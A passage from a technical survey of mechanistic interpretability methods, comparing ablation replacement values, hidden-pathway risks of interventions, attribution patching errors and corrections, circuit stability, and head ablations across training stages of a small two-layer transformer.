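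Other experiments found almost no difference between zeros and means. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) studied neurons, meaning the individual numbers in a head's output before the projection. It proposed peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value, and compared it with other methods on two text generators (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), a model that fills in masked words (RoBERTa Large) and an image classifier (ViT). The table gives the loss with a random half of the attention neurons replaced.

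| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 to 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 to 5.88 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 to 10.09 |
| ViT | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

Most of these neurons have activations distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so the peak, the mean and zero are nearly the same number and give similar results. They are like head B in the two-head example, which has no constant part to remove. The median component of GPT-2 small is evidently different, since replacing it with zero did three times as much damage as replacing it with its mean.

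Resampling did much more harm than any constant. The ranges in the table cover replacement values taken from random characters, random tokens and text generated by OPT. ViT had only one source, random pixels. These inputs are stranger than the ordinary texts normally used in resample ablation, so the experiment probably overstates the difference. Pochinkov and colleagues also chose neurons at random rather than ranking them, so their results cannot show whether the methods would pick out the same heads.

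Mean and resample ablation agree most closely in a test of a single head. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They ablated the strongest of these in Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12, on 128 samples of the model's training text. At each token where the ablation raised the loss, they checked which of several behaviours the head was showing. The table gives the share of the total increase in loss that fell on tokens where the head was predicting a successor.

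| Effect of the head | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, straight to the output | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect, only through later components | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

The choice of route affects the result far more than the choice of replacement. The head also completes acronyms, predicts larger numbers and copies earlier tokens. For the indirect and total effects, the shares of these behaviours differ by at most 2.2 percentage points between the two methods. "Indirect" has a narrower meaning here than in mediation analysis, where it includes everything that passes through the head.

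Two methods can agree on shares even if they differ in the size of the effects they measure. If resampling doubled every increase in loss, as it doubles the error in the simple model, all the shares would stay the same. Gould and colleagues also averaged the results of several resampling runs, which removes much of the noise. Their comparison is good evidence that the description of the head's behaviour does not depend on the replacement value, but it does not measure how much the two methods differ on the head's overall importance.

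### Activations outside the normal range

A common concern in these comparisons is that a replacement may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exchanging single coordinates between normal activations must eventually produce such states.

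In their simplest case, the normal activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, with positions measured from its centre. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on the edge. An exchange that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same problem arises with every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. If no exchange left the shape, repeated exchanges would reach every combination of the values its coordinates can take, and those combinations make up a box. The proof shows only that some exchanges leave the shape, and many stay inside it.

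Resample ablation similarly gives an attention head an output that it produces on some text, while the other heads keep their outputs for the current text. The combination may never occur normally, even though each part does. This qualifies Redwood Research's argument that resampling keeps values within their usual distribution.

Li and Janson think a replacement value should be judged by whether it inserts false information, rather than by whether it falls outside the normal range. The other neurons in a layer often almost determine one neuron's value, so nearly any intervention creates an abnormal combination, even when it does no harm. A perfectly normal value can also make the model treat one input as another.

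Grant and colleagues also distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. A departure is harmless to a claim about a layer's output if the layer ignores it. For example, a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W ignores an added part v if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. A departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer after the intervention. The experiment can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

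They illustrate this with a network that takes four numbers and has three units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural inputs. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

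| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

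Both interventions succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the changed vector to the nearest mixture of the two A inputs, unit 3 became inactive and the answer went back to B. They take this as confirmation that the departure from natural activations caused the switch. But the test is harsh, because the nearest mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two natural A inputs, and the network classifies that average as B. Mean ablation could insert a value like this.

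A hidden pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network with a context input and a third answer, C, the first changed vector gives C once the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas the four natural inputs give C only above 1.25. A researcher who tests only low context values would miss this error.

### Scoring detectors against planted pathways

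Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones in a real model, because nobody knows which interventions there succeed for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) created cases with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway consists of units that respond only when activity in a chosen direction exceeds the highest level seen on any test prompt, so it does not change the model's normal answers. After a successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathway off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

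They ran about 1.4 million interventions on prompts testing verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet") and pronouns ("The king from Paris said that"). Each one replaced or shifted the residual stream at one token, rather than the output of one head.

An obvious way to detect a wrong mechanism is to measure how far the new activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen propose a test further downstream. It reruns the model while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

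score = (loss of logit difference under the limits) / (median size of the natural logit difference)

The score is zero if the limits do not weaken the decision. A variant first moves each layer's activity towards similar natural activity, to catch unusual combinations of normal values. The table shows the probability that each detector scores a wrong-mechanism success higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Each range covers the averages for four models and two tasks.

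| Detector | Pathways that push neurons outside their range | Pathways that keep every neuron within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Limiting each neuron's range | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Moving towards natural activity first | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Distance from natural activations is often worse than chance at identifying genuine successes, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A researcher who trusted an intervention in these models because it stayed close to natural activations would therefore have been misled.

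The scores in the middle column are high partly because those pathways produce exactly the kind of activity that the test suppresses. Liu and Chen treat these pathways as a check that the test works. The right-hand column is more informative, and it shows that no detector is reliable across all models and tasks.

In the original models, without planted pathways, replacing the whole activation with the one from a paired prompt never relied on neurons outside their range across the 11 combinations of model and task. With the other standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes relied on such neurons. This is reassuring for activation patching with swapped inputs, but the check has limits. It caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when planted pathways pushed neurons outside their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when they did not. It also covers only MLP neurons at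 the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention. Liu and Chen did not test noise, zeros or means as replacement values.

Interventions found by gradient descent were much more likely to use the planted pathways. One such method, distributed alignment search, looks for a direction in the activations that changes the answer when swapped between two prompts. In models with out-of-range pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural downstream activity during the search reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

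Optimal ablation also uses gradient descent to choose what it inserts, so it may face a similar risk. It has much less freedom, because it uses the same constant for every prompt and that constant cannot encode the answer to any of them. But a constant that lowers the loss by activating an otherwise idle part of the model would still count as an improvement. The proof that no independent replacement has a lower expected loss does not show which mechanism achieves that loss.

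## The cost of exact patching and the error of gradient estimates

Exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for every component and every replacement value, so comparing several values multiplies the number of runs. This is practical for the heads of a small model. For the connections between components, or for a model saved at hundreds of points in training, researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. The estimates take very little compute, but some are very inaccurate.

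### Counting the runs

Zeroing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt, plus one normal run for comparison. Mean ablation takes the same number, plus earlier runs on the reference texts to compute the averages. Resample ablation takes 144 runs for each draw, plus one run for each replacement text to store its activations. Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for each head, which takes many forward and backward passes.

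There are far more edges than heads. A head in layer l, counting from 0, can read from the token embeddings and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in each earlier layer, so it has 1 + 13l incoming edges. The 144 heads together have 10,440 incoming edges, and the edges into the MLP layers and the final output bring the total to 11,611. Many studies count the edges into a head's query, key and value separately, which raises the total to 32,491. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B.

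According to Méloux and colleagues, exact edge scores take two forward passes per edge and prompt. For 32,491 edges and 1,000 prompts that is about 65 million passes, or half as many if the researcher stores the result of each clean run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared search methods on three tasks but left exact patching out of the two that used GPT-2 small, because it needed too much compute. ACDC tests edges one at a time, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so their statement that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of components seems too pessimistic. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), ACDC tests upstream edges only where it has kept an edge, so a strict threshold also shortens the search.

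Miller and colleagues point out that the number of whole paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can skip the heads or pass through one of the 12, and then skip the MLP or pass through it, which makes 26 options. Twelve layers give 26¹², or about 95 quadrillion paths.

Following a model through training multiplies these figures by the number of checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154 released checkpoints. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, so ablating each head at each checkpoint takes 22,176 evaluations per replacement value, each over a whole set of prompts. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads and takes 157,696. Scoring every edge of Pythia-160M instead of every head would take about 1.8 million evaluations.

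Better software makes each run faster. Miller and colleagues timed ACDC on a two-layer model with half a million parameters, using both the official code and their own library, AutoCircuit. AutoCircuit was significantly faster. The number of edges kept in the circuit strongly affected the official code's running time but not AutoCircuit's. Because the model was so small, these results may not carry over to GPT-2.

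### One backward pass for all components

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a straight-line estimate, the same kind that HISP uses to rank components. Let a be a head's output in the normal run, r its replacement, and F(r) the measure, such as the logit difference, after the replacement. If g is the gradient of F at the normal output, then for small changes

F(r) ≈ F(a) + (r − a) · g

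estimated effect = (r − a) · g

A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives g for every component at once. For one pair of prompts, attribution patching therefore needs a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass on the clean one, however many components the model has. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. For the heads of Pythia-160M at 154 checkpoints, that is about 616 forward passes per pair of prompts instead of 22,176.

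The gradient does not depend on the replacement value. Once a researcher has stored a and g, trying another fixed value costs only a dot product. Suppose a head's output is a = (4, 1) and the gradient is g = (0.5, 1):

| Replacement | r | r − a | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (−4, −1) | −3 |
| Mean | (3, 1) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Output on a paired prompt | (4, −1) | (0, −2) | −2 |

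Restoring starts from the corrupted run, so it needs the gradient from that run instead.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's effect using pairs of real prompts. It excludes replacing the component's output with zero or a mean, because the component may never produce those values. The gradient formula can still be applied to these replacements, but zero is often far from a head's normal output, and a linear estimate tends to become less accurate with distance.

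The straight-line approximation also removes the distinction between resample and mean ablation that the earlier comparisons relied on. Averaged over many random inputs x′, the estimate for resample ablation is the average of (a(x′) − a) · g, which equals (m − a) · g, the estimate for mean ablation. Attribution patching therefore does not capture the additional damage that resampling does by adding noise. In the earlier model that passes a single number on, it gives an estimate of zero for every ablation, because the squared error (r − a)² is at its minimum when r = a, where the gradient is zero.

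Syed and colleagues describe the same failure for the KL divergence from the full model's prediction. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been replaced, so its gradient there is also zero. They used measures such as the logit difference instead.

Their main contribution is a version for edges, edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to a later component v,

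estimated effect = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient at v's input)

All edges into v share the same gradient, so one backward pass is enough for all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

### Where the slope misleads

A gradient estimate extends the slope at the starting point in a straight line, which can greatly underestimate the change in an attention weight. If only one key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve as its attention score changes, and the curve flattens at both ends. Suppose the position has a weight of 0.9975, and patching the key lowers its score by 6. The weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the estimated change is −0.015, less than a thirtieth of the true change.

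Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B far too low, and they attribute much of this error to saturated attention. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes. This recomputation doesn't help when the researcher replaces a head's output, because that head has already computed its attention.

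AtP\* also addresses effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by a ninth, the total comes out as zero and the head falls to the bottom of the ranking. Heads with backups, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small, have such effects. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 1.0. This method takes 12 more backward passes in GPT-2 small and can overstate a head's total effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a shortlist and patch the top candidates exactly. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound what the shortlist could have missed.

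Integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the normal value and the replacement. In the attention example, four evenly spaced points starting from the normal value give an estimate of −0.31 instead of −0.015, and more points bring it closer to −0.4975. The edge version, EAP-IG, moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in small steps, so each step gives the slopes for every edge. It also works with the KL divergence, because its slope is zero only at the start.

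This shortcut introduces another error, because a component's output may change unevenly as the input moves. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose multiplying each slope by the change in the component's output during that step, where EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change. Suppose the input moves from 0 to 1 and two components contribute to the output separately:

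| Component's output | Contribution to the result | True effect | Integrated gradients | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t² (where t is the input) | Square of its output | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| t | 0.8 times its output | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Integrated gradients rank the weaker component first. Wu and colleagues prove that their version always ranks components correctly when contributions simply add up, as in this example. Contributions in a transformer often interact, and the proof does not cover those cases.

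### How large the errors are

On the Docstring task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between edge scores from attribution patching and exact patching (R² = 0.27). They conclude from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the low slope reflects scatter more than a general doubling. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two sets of scores' standard deviations, and an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the standard deviations must be about equal. The estimates for some of the most extreme edges were nevertheless too large.

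Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Writing δ for r − a, they add the next term of the expansion to the straight line:

corrected estimate = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the head's output changes. In the squared-error model the first term is zero and the second is (r − a)², so the corrected estimate is exact. In a language model the correction reduces the error but does not eliminate it. A researcher can reduce the remaining error by dividing the change into K steps, and the theoretical upper bound on that error falls with the square of K.

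The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Integrated gradients used ten steps for each component separately.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
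| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

The corrections help least where the errors are largest. On factual recall, even five steps leave errors of 41 to 64 per cent in these models. In Pythia-410M on IOI, a single step more than doubles the error because the replacement is so far from the normal output. Zhang and Wang cite reductions of 72 to 90 per cent for attention heads, but in their main comparison of 14 model-task combinations, only one single-step reduction exceeds 62 per cent.

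They trace most of the error to how later layers respond. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors of more than 750 per cent. This suggests that correcting only the next step of the computation, as AtP\* does by recomputing attention, leaves much of the error, though they did not include AtP\* in the comparison.

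The errors can change which heads a researcher finds. In GPT-2 on IOI, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect under exact patching but ranked 27th under attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, but in the original circuit it is a previous token head.) Attribution patching still found 95 per cent of the top 20 heads.

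The correction may not save computation compared with exact patching. It takes two backward passes per head, while exact patching takes one forward pass per head and has no approximation error. Zhang and Wang propose using a reliability score to find heads with doubtful estimates and correcting only those. But the score is |δᵀHδ| divided by twice the size of the first estimate, so calculating it already requires the quantity that the one-step correction adds. Selecting heads this way can save computation only for corrections with more steps.

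In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly and add the median error of their estimates to the estimates for unmeasured components. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when all 256 were used on the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 is 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer, it was 14 to 18 per cent lower.

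The sample has to be representative. When they used the median error of the components with the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. The time saved also depends on the task. On IOI, their method took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the error in Gemma-2-9B below 1 per cent of the total effect, while checking the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, checking 32 neurons was enough and took a third of the time.

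They also tried correcting the estimates by learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52 per cent on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Averaging over more prompts does not remove an error that recurs in the same direction.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

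Exact effects vary between prompts as well. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. With EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

An average over many prompts can be reliable despite this variation. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5 per cent of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10 per cent if the standard deviation equals the mean. The cut-off for including edges in a circuit is a greater difficulty, because when many edges have similar scores, small errors can change which ones are included.

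To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, then repeated the search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their edges. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an index of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

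The replacement value also affected the result. In the instruction-tuned Llama model on the Greater-Than task, changing from mean ablation to paired prompts with the same estimator reduced the index to 0.57. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so this error rate gives no reason to prefer either. On IOI, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. Large differences between circuits that perform so poorly are weak evidence that good circuits would also be unstable.

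Wu and colleagues distinguish three sources of variation. To study resampling, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and searched for circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Their step-by-step version of integrated gradients gave circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

Rephrasing caused a larger problem when researchers searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, because the circuits depended on the sentence template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. This seems to conflict with the index of 0.80 for paraphrases. A likely reason is that Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a dataset before selecting edges, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

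The third source of variation is largely an artefact of the score. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

|1 − (change in the circuit's measure) / (change in the full model's measure)|

where both changes are from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. As with the IOI scores for single prompts, dividing by a number close to zero inflates the result. One prompt in their data reached about 20. Very high scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's measure hardly changed, and the absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Comparing unfaithfulness between prompts therefore does not show which circuit is better.

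### Which estimators find circuits best

An estimator can measure individual effects badly and still find a good circuit, because the circuit depends only on which edges rank highest. Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered the known circuit best on two of three tasks, even though its estimates matched exact patching only weakly. ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third. On the Docstring task, using EAP to remove most edges and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than EAP alone. The reference circuits were hand-made and have the limitations described earlier.

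GIM is a gradient method designed to find faithful circuits. When Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single components, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. A researcher who wants to know how much each head matters may therefore need a different estimator from one who wants a small circuit that works.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests the second of these aims. Participants submit circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, and the benchmark scores submissions by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several estimators and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB. Both strategies reduce the influence of any one noisy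 score, which fits the evidence on variance.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) ranks heads without corrupted prompts. The method uses five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts and calculates the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. It averages the gradients over each prompt's paraphrases, then looks for directions that the 100 averages share within each layer's attention heads or MLP. A head ranks high if the gradients in its layer agree and its own weights account for much of the shared directions.

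On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method generally matched or outperformed EAP and EAP-IG. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads all belong to the known 26-head circuit, as do the top ten from EAP-IG. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two circuit heads. Rankings that used only the size or only the direction of the same gradients did much worse.

The method inserts nothing, so its ranking of heads cannot depend on a replacement value. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the selected heads mattered by patching them between clean and corrupted prompts, so their test does depend on the replacement value. It therefore favours heads whose output differs between the paired prompts.

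## A two-layer transformer followed through five training stages

In a small enough model, researchers can ablate every head at many checkpoints without needing gradient estimates. George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), using zero, mean and resample ablation on a model with 16 heads. (He is not the Wang who traced the IOI circuit or the one who ablated groups of induction heads.) They compared the three sets of results with one another and with the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a model's weights have to be set.

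The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Wang and colleagues write head 5 in layer 1 as 1:5, counting layers and heads from 0. The heads in layer 1 are the last before the logits, so no later head can compensate when a researcher ablates them. This makes self-repair, as found in GPT-2 small, much less of a problem.

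### The five stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues had already trained this model and divided its training into five stages in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024).

| Stage | Steps | What the model learns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Bigrams (which token tends to follow the current one) | Predictions come within 0.3 nats of the best match to bigram frequencies |
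| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on such sequences falls faster than on other text |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads | 0:1 and 0:4 attend more to the preceding token |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads | Prefix matching rises in 1:6 and 1:7, and the model gains more from context |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | Convergence | No significant change found |

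Part of the evidence for LM2 comes from an ablation in which Hoogland and colleagues zeroed the position embedding, the vectors that encode each token's position, at each checkpoint. This made almost no difference to the loss until about step 900, after which the loss without the embedding rose well above normal. Resampling the embedding would have changed nothing, as with the position edge in the compiled model, so zero is a sensible replacement.

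Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries between stages using the learning coefficient of the whole model. They estimated it at successive checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat. This method picks out changes that are not visible in the loss curve, but the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for "nearly flat". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the estimated coefficient as jumping when a new piece of internal structure forms. In this model, however, the coefficient fell during LM3, and Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation for such decreases.

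LM3 is also the least well established of the stages. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their training runs, which used different random seeds. Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way and found that some runs had no LM3.

### What the three ablations show

For resample ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output on each text with its output on another text from the same batch of 25. For mean ablation, they replaced it with the head's average output over the dataset on which they measured the loss. The table shows how the ablation scores of the more distinctive heads changed during training. Most of the other heads are multigram heads, which help predict common token sequences, sometimes with gaps.

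| Head | Role at the end of training | Ablation score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4 | Previous-token heads | Rises in LM4 |
| 0:5 | Current-token head | Rises from late LM2, peaks in LM4, then falls; clearest under resampling |
| 1:7 | Induction head | Rises clearly in LM4 |
| 1:6 | Induction head | Less distinctive, but differs in shape from the multigram heads |
| 0:0 | Multigram head | Far above the other layer-0 multigram heads until LM5 |
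| 1:3 | Multigram head for pairs such as "neither … nor" | Peaks between LM2 and LM3 under zero ablation only |

The previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 begin to attend more to the preceding token in LM3, but their scores show that the model's reliance on them grows in LM4, when the model forms the induction heads that read their output. A researcher who looked only at attention patterns would date this increase in reliance too early.

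Ablation also showed that induction head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before the other induction head, 1:6. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated one of the two at each checkpoint and measured how much the model still gained from context, to see what the other could do without it.

The high scores of head 0:0 reflect a temporary role. At step 8,500 it spreads its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, and by the end of training it has largely stopped doing so. Other heads exchange tasks. Head 0:0 at first predicts "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", and 1:0 later takes this over. (Heads in larger models change roles too.)

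The three methods mostly give curves of the same shape, with head 1:3 the clear exception. Wang and colleagues report its additional peak without explaining it. A temporary rise in the constant part of the head's output could be the cause, since only zero ablation removes that part. Because head 1:3 is in the last layer, such a constant would act much like a fixed bonus or penalty for certain tokens. The model may have relied on this bias for a while and later moved it elsewhere. If so, the peak reflects a real change in the weights, but head 1:3 was not supplying more information about the text at that stage.

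Wang and colleagues found that resampling distinguished the types of head most clearly, which they consider an advantage. Final resampling scores also ranked the heads in nearly the same order as learning coefficients did. But they used mean ablation in the rest of the paper because the practical differences were small. Their preference for resampling is based on how the curves look, and part of the clarity may come from scale. In the single-number model, resampling scores are twice the mean-ablation scores, which spreads the curves further apart without adding any information.

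Their reference categories also depend partly on ablation, so using them to evaluate ablation is partly circular. To find out what a head does, they mean-ablated it and checked which patterns fitted the 1,000 tokens, from a sample of 100,000, whose loss increased most. Attention scores identify the previous-token and induction heads without ablation, so the circularity mainly affects the multigram heads.

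### Path patching into head 1:5

Head 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks, and these closing marks make up 98 per cent of the tokens its ablation harms most. Ablating head 0:7 at the end of training harms similar tokens, but at step 8,500 that head was still helping to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". Wang and colleagues suspected that the multigram heads in layer 0 had partly stopped predicting tokens themselves and begun to supply information to heads in layer 1.

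They tested this on artificial sentences containing parentheses, at checkpoints throughout training:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded the loss.
2. They mean-ablated the layer-0 multigram heads and stored the output that 1:5 computed from this altered input.
3. They ran the model again with the layer-0 heads intact, but replaced the output of 1:5 with the stored one.
4. They compared the loss with that of the normal run.

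The increase in loss measures only what the layer-0 heads contribute through 1:5, because the third step leaves their other effects intact. In GPT-2 small, researchers had to freeze the heads between sender and receiver. The two-layer model doesn't need this step, because no head lies between layer 0 and 1:5 or between 1:5 and the logits.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also mean-ablated head 1:5 itself, which raised the loss sharply. Removing only the layer-0 heads' contribution began to raise the loss on nested brackets at about the time they had predicted from the learning coefficients. On brackets that were not nested, it raised the loss somewhat during LM4 but little by the end of training. Head 1:5 can evidently close a simple bracket without the layer-0 multigram heads, but it seems to need them to keep track of nesting.

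The weights also give independent support, since during LM4 the keys of the layer-1 multigram heads began to read more from the directions that the layer-0 multigram heads write to. Wang and colleagues ablated the layer-0 multigram heads together, so the experiment does not show which of them matters. Ablating the other three layer-0 heads in the same way would show whether the effect is specific to multigram heads.

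### The local learning coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced this measure, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can give the same predictions. Consider all weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is less than t above the minimum, and let V(t) be the volume they fill. The coefficient λ describes how fast this volume shrinks as t gets smaller:

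λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], for very small t

The learning coefficient λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the weights with loss at most t run from −√t to √t. Halving t divides the length of this range by √2, which takes half a bit more to specify, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the range shrinks more slowly and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

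For independent weights, the contributions to λ add up, so a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ gives λ = 1. A model with d weights that each contribute a w² term to the loss has λ = d/2. Redundancy lowers λ, so researchers treat it as a measure of complexity.

Nobody can compute such volumes for millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues sampled instead. Starting from the trained weights w\*, the sampler takes small steps that combine the downhill direction of the loss, random noise and a pull back towards w\*. The estimate is

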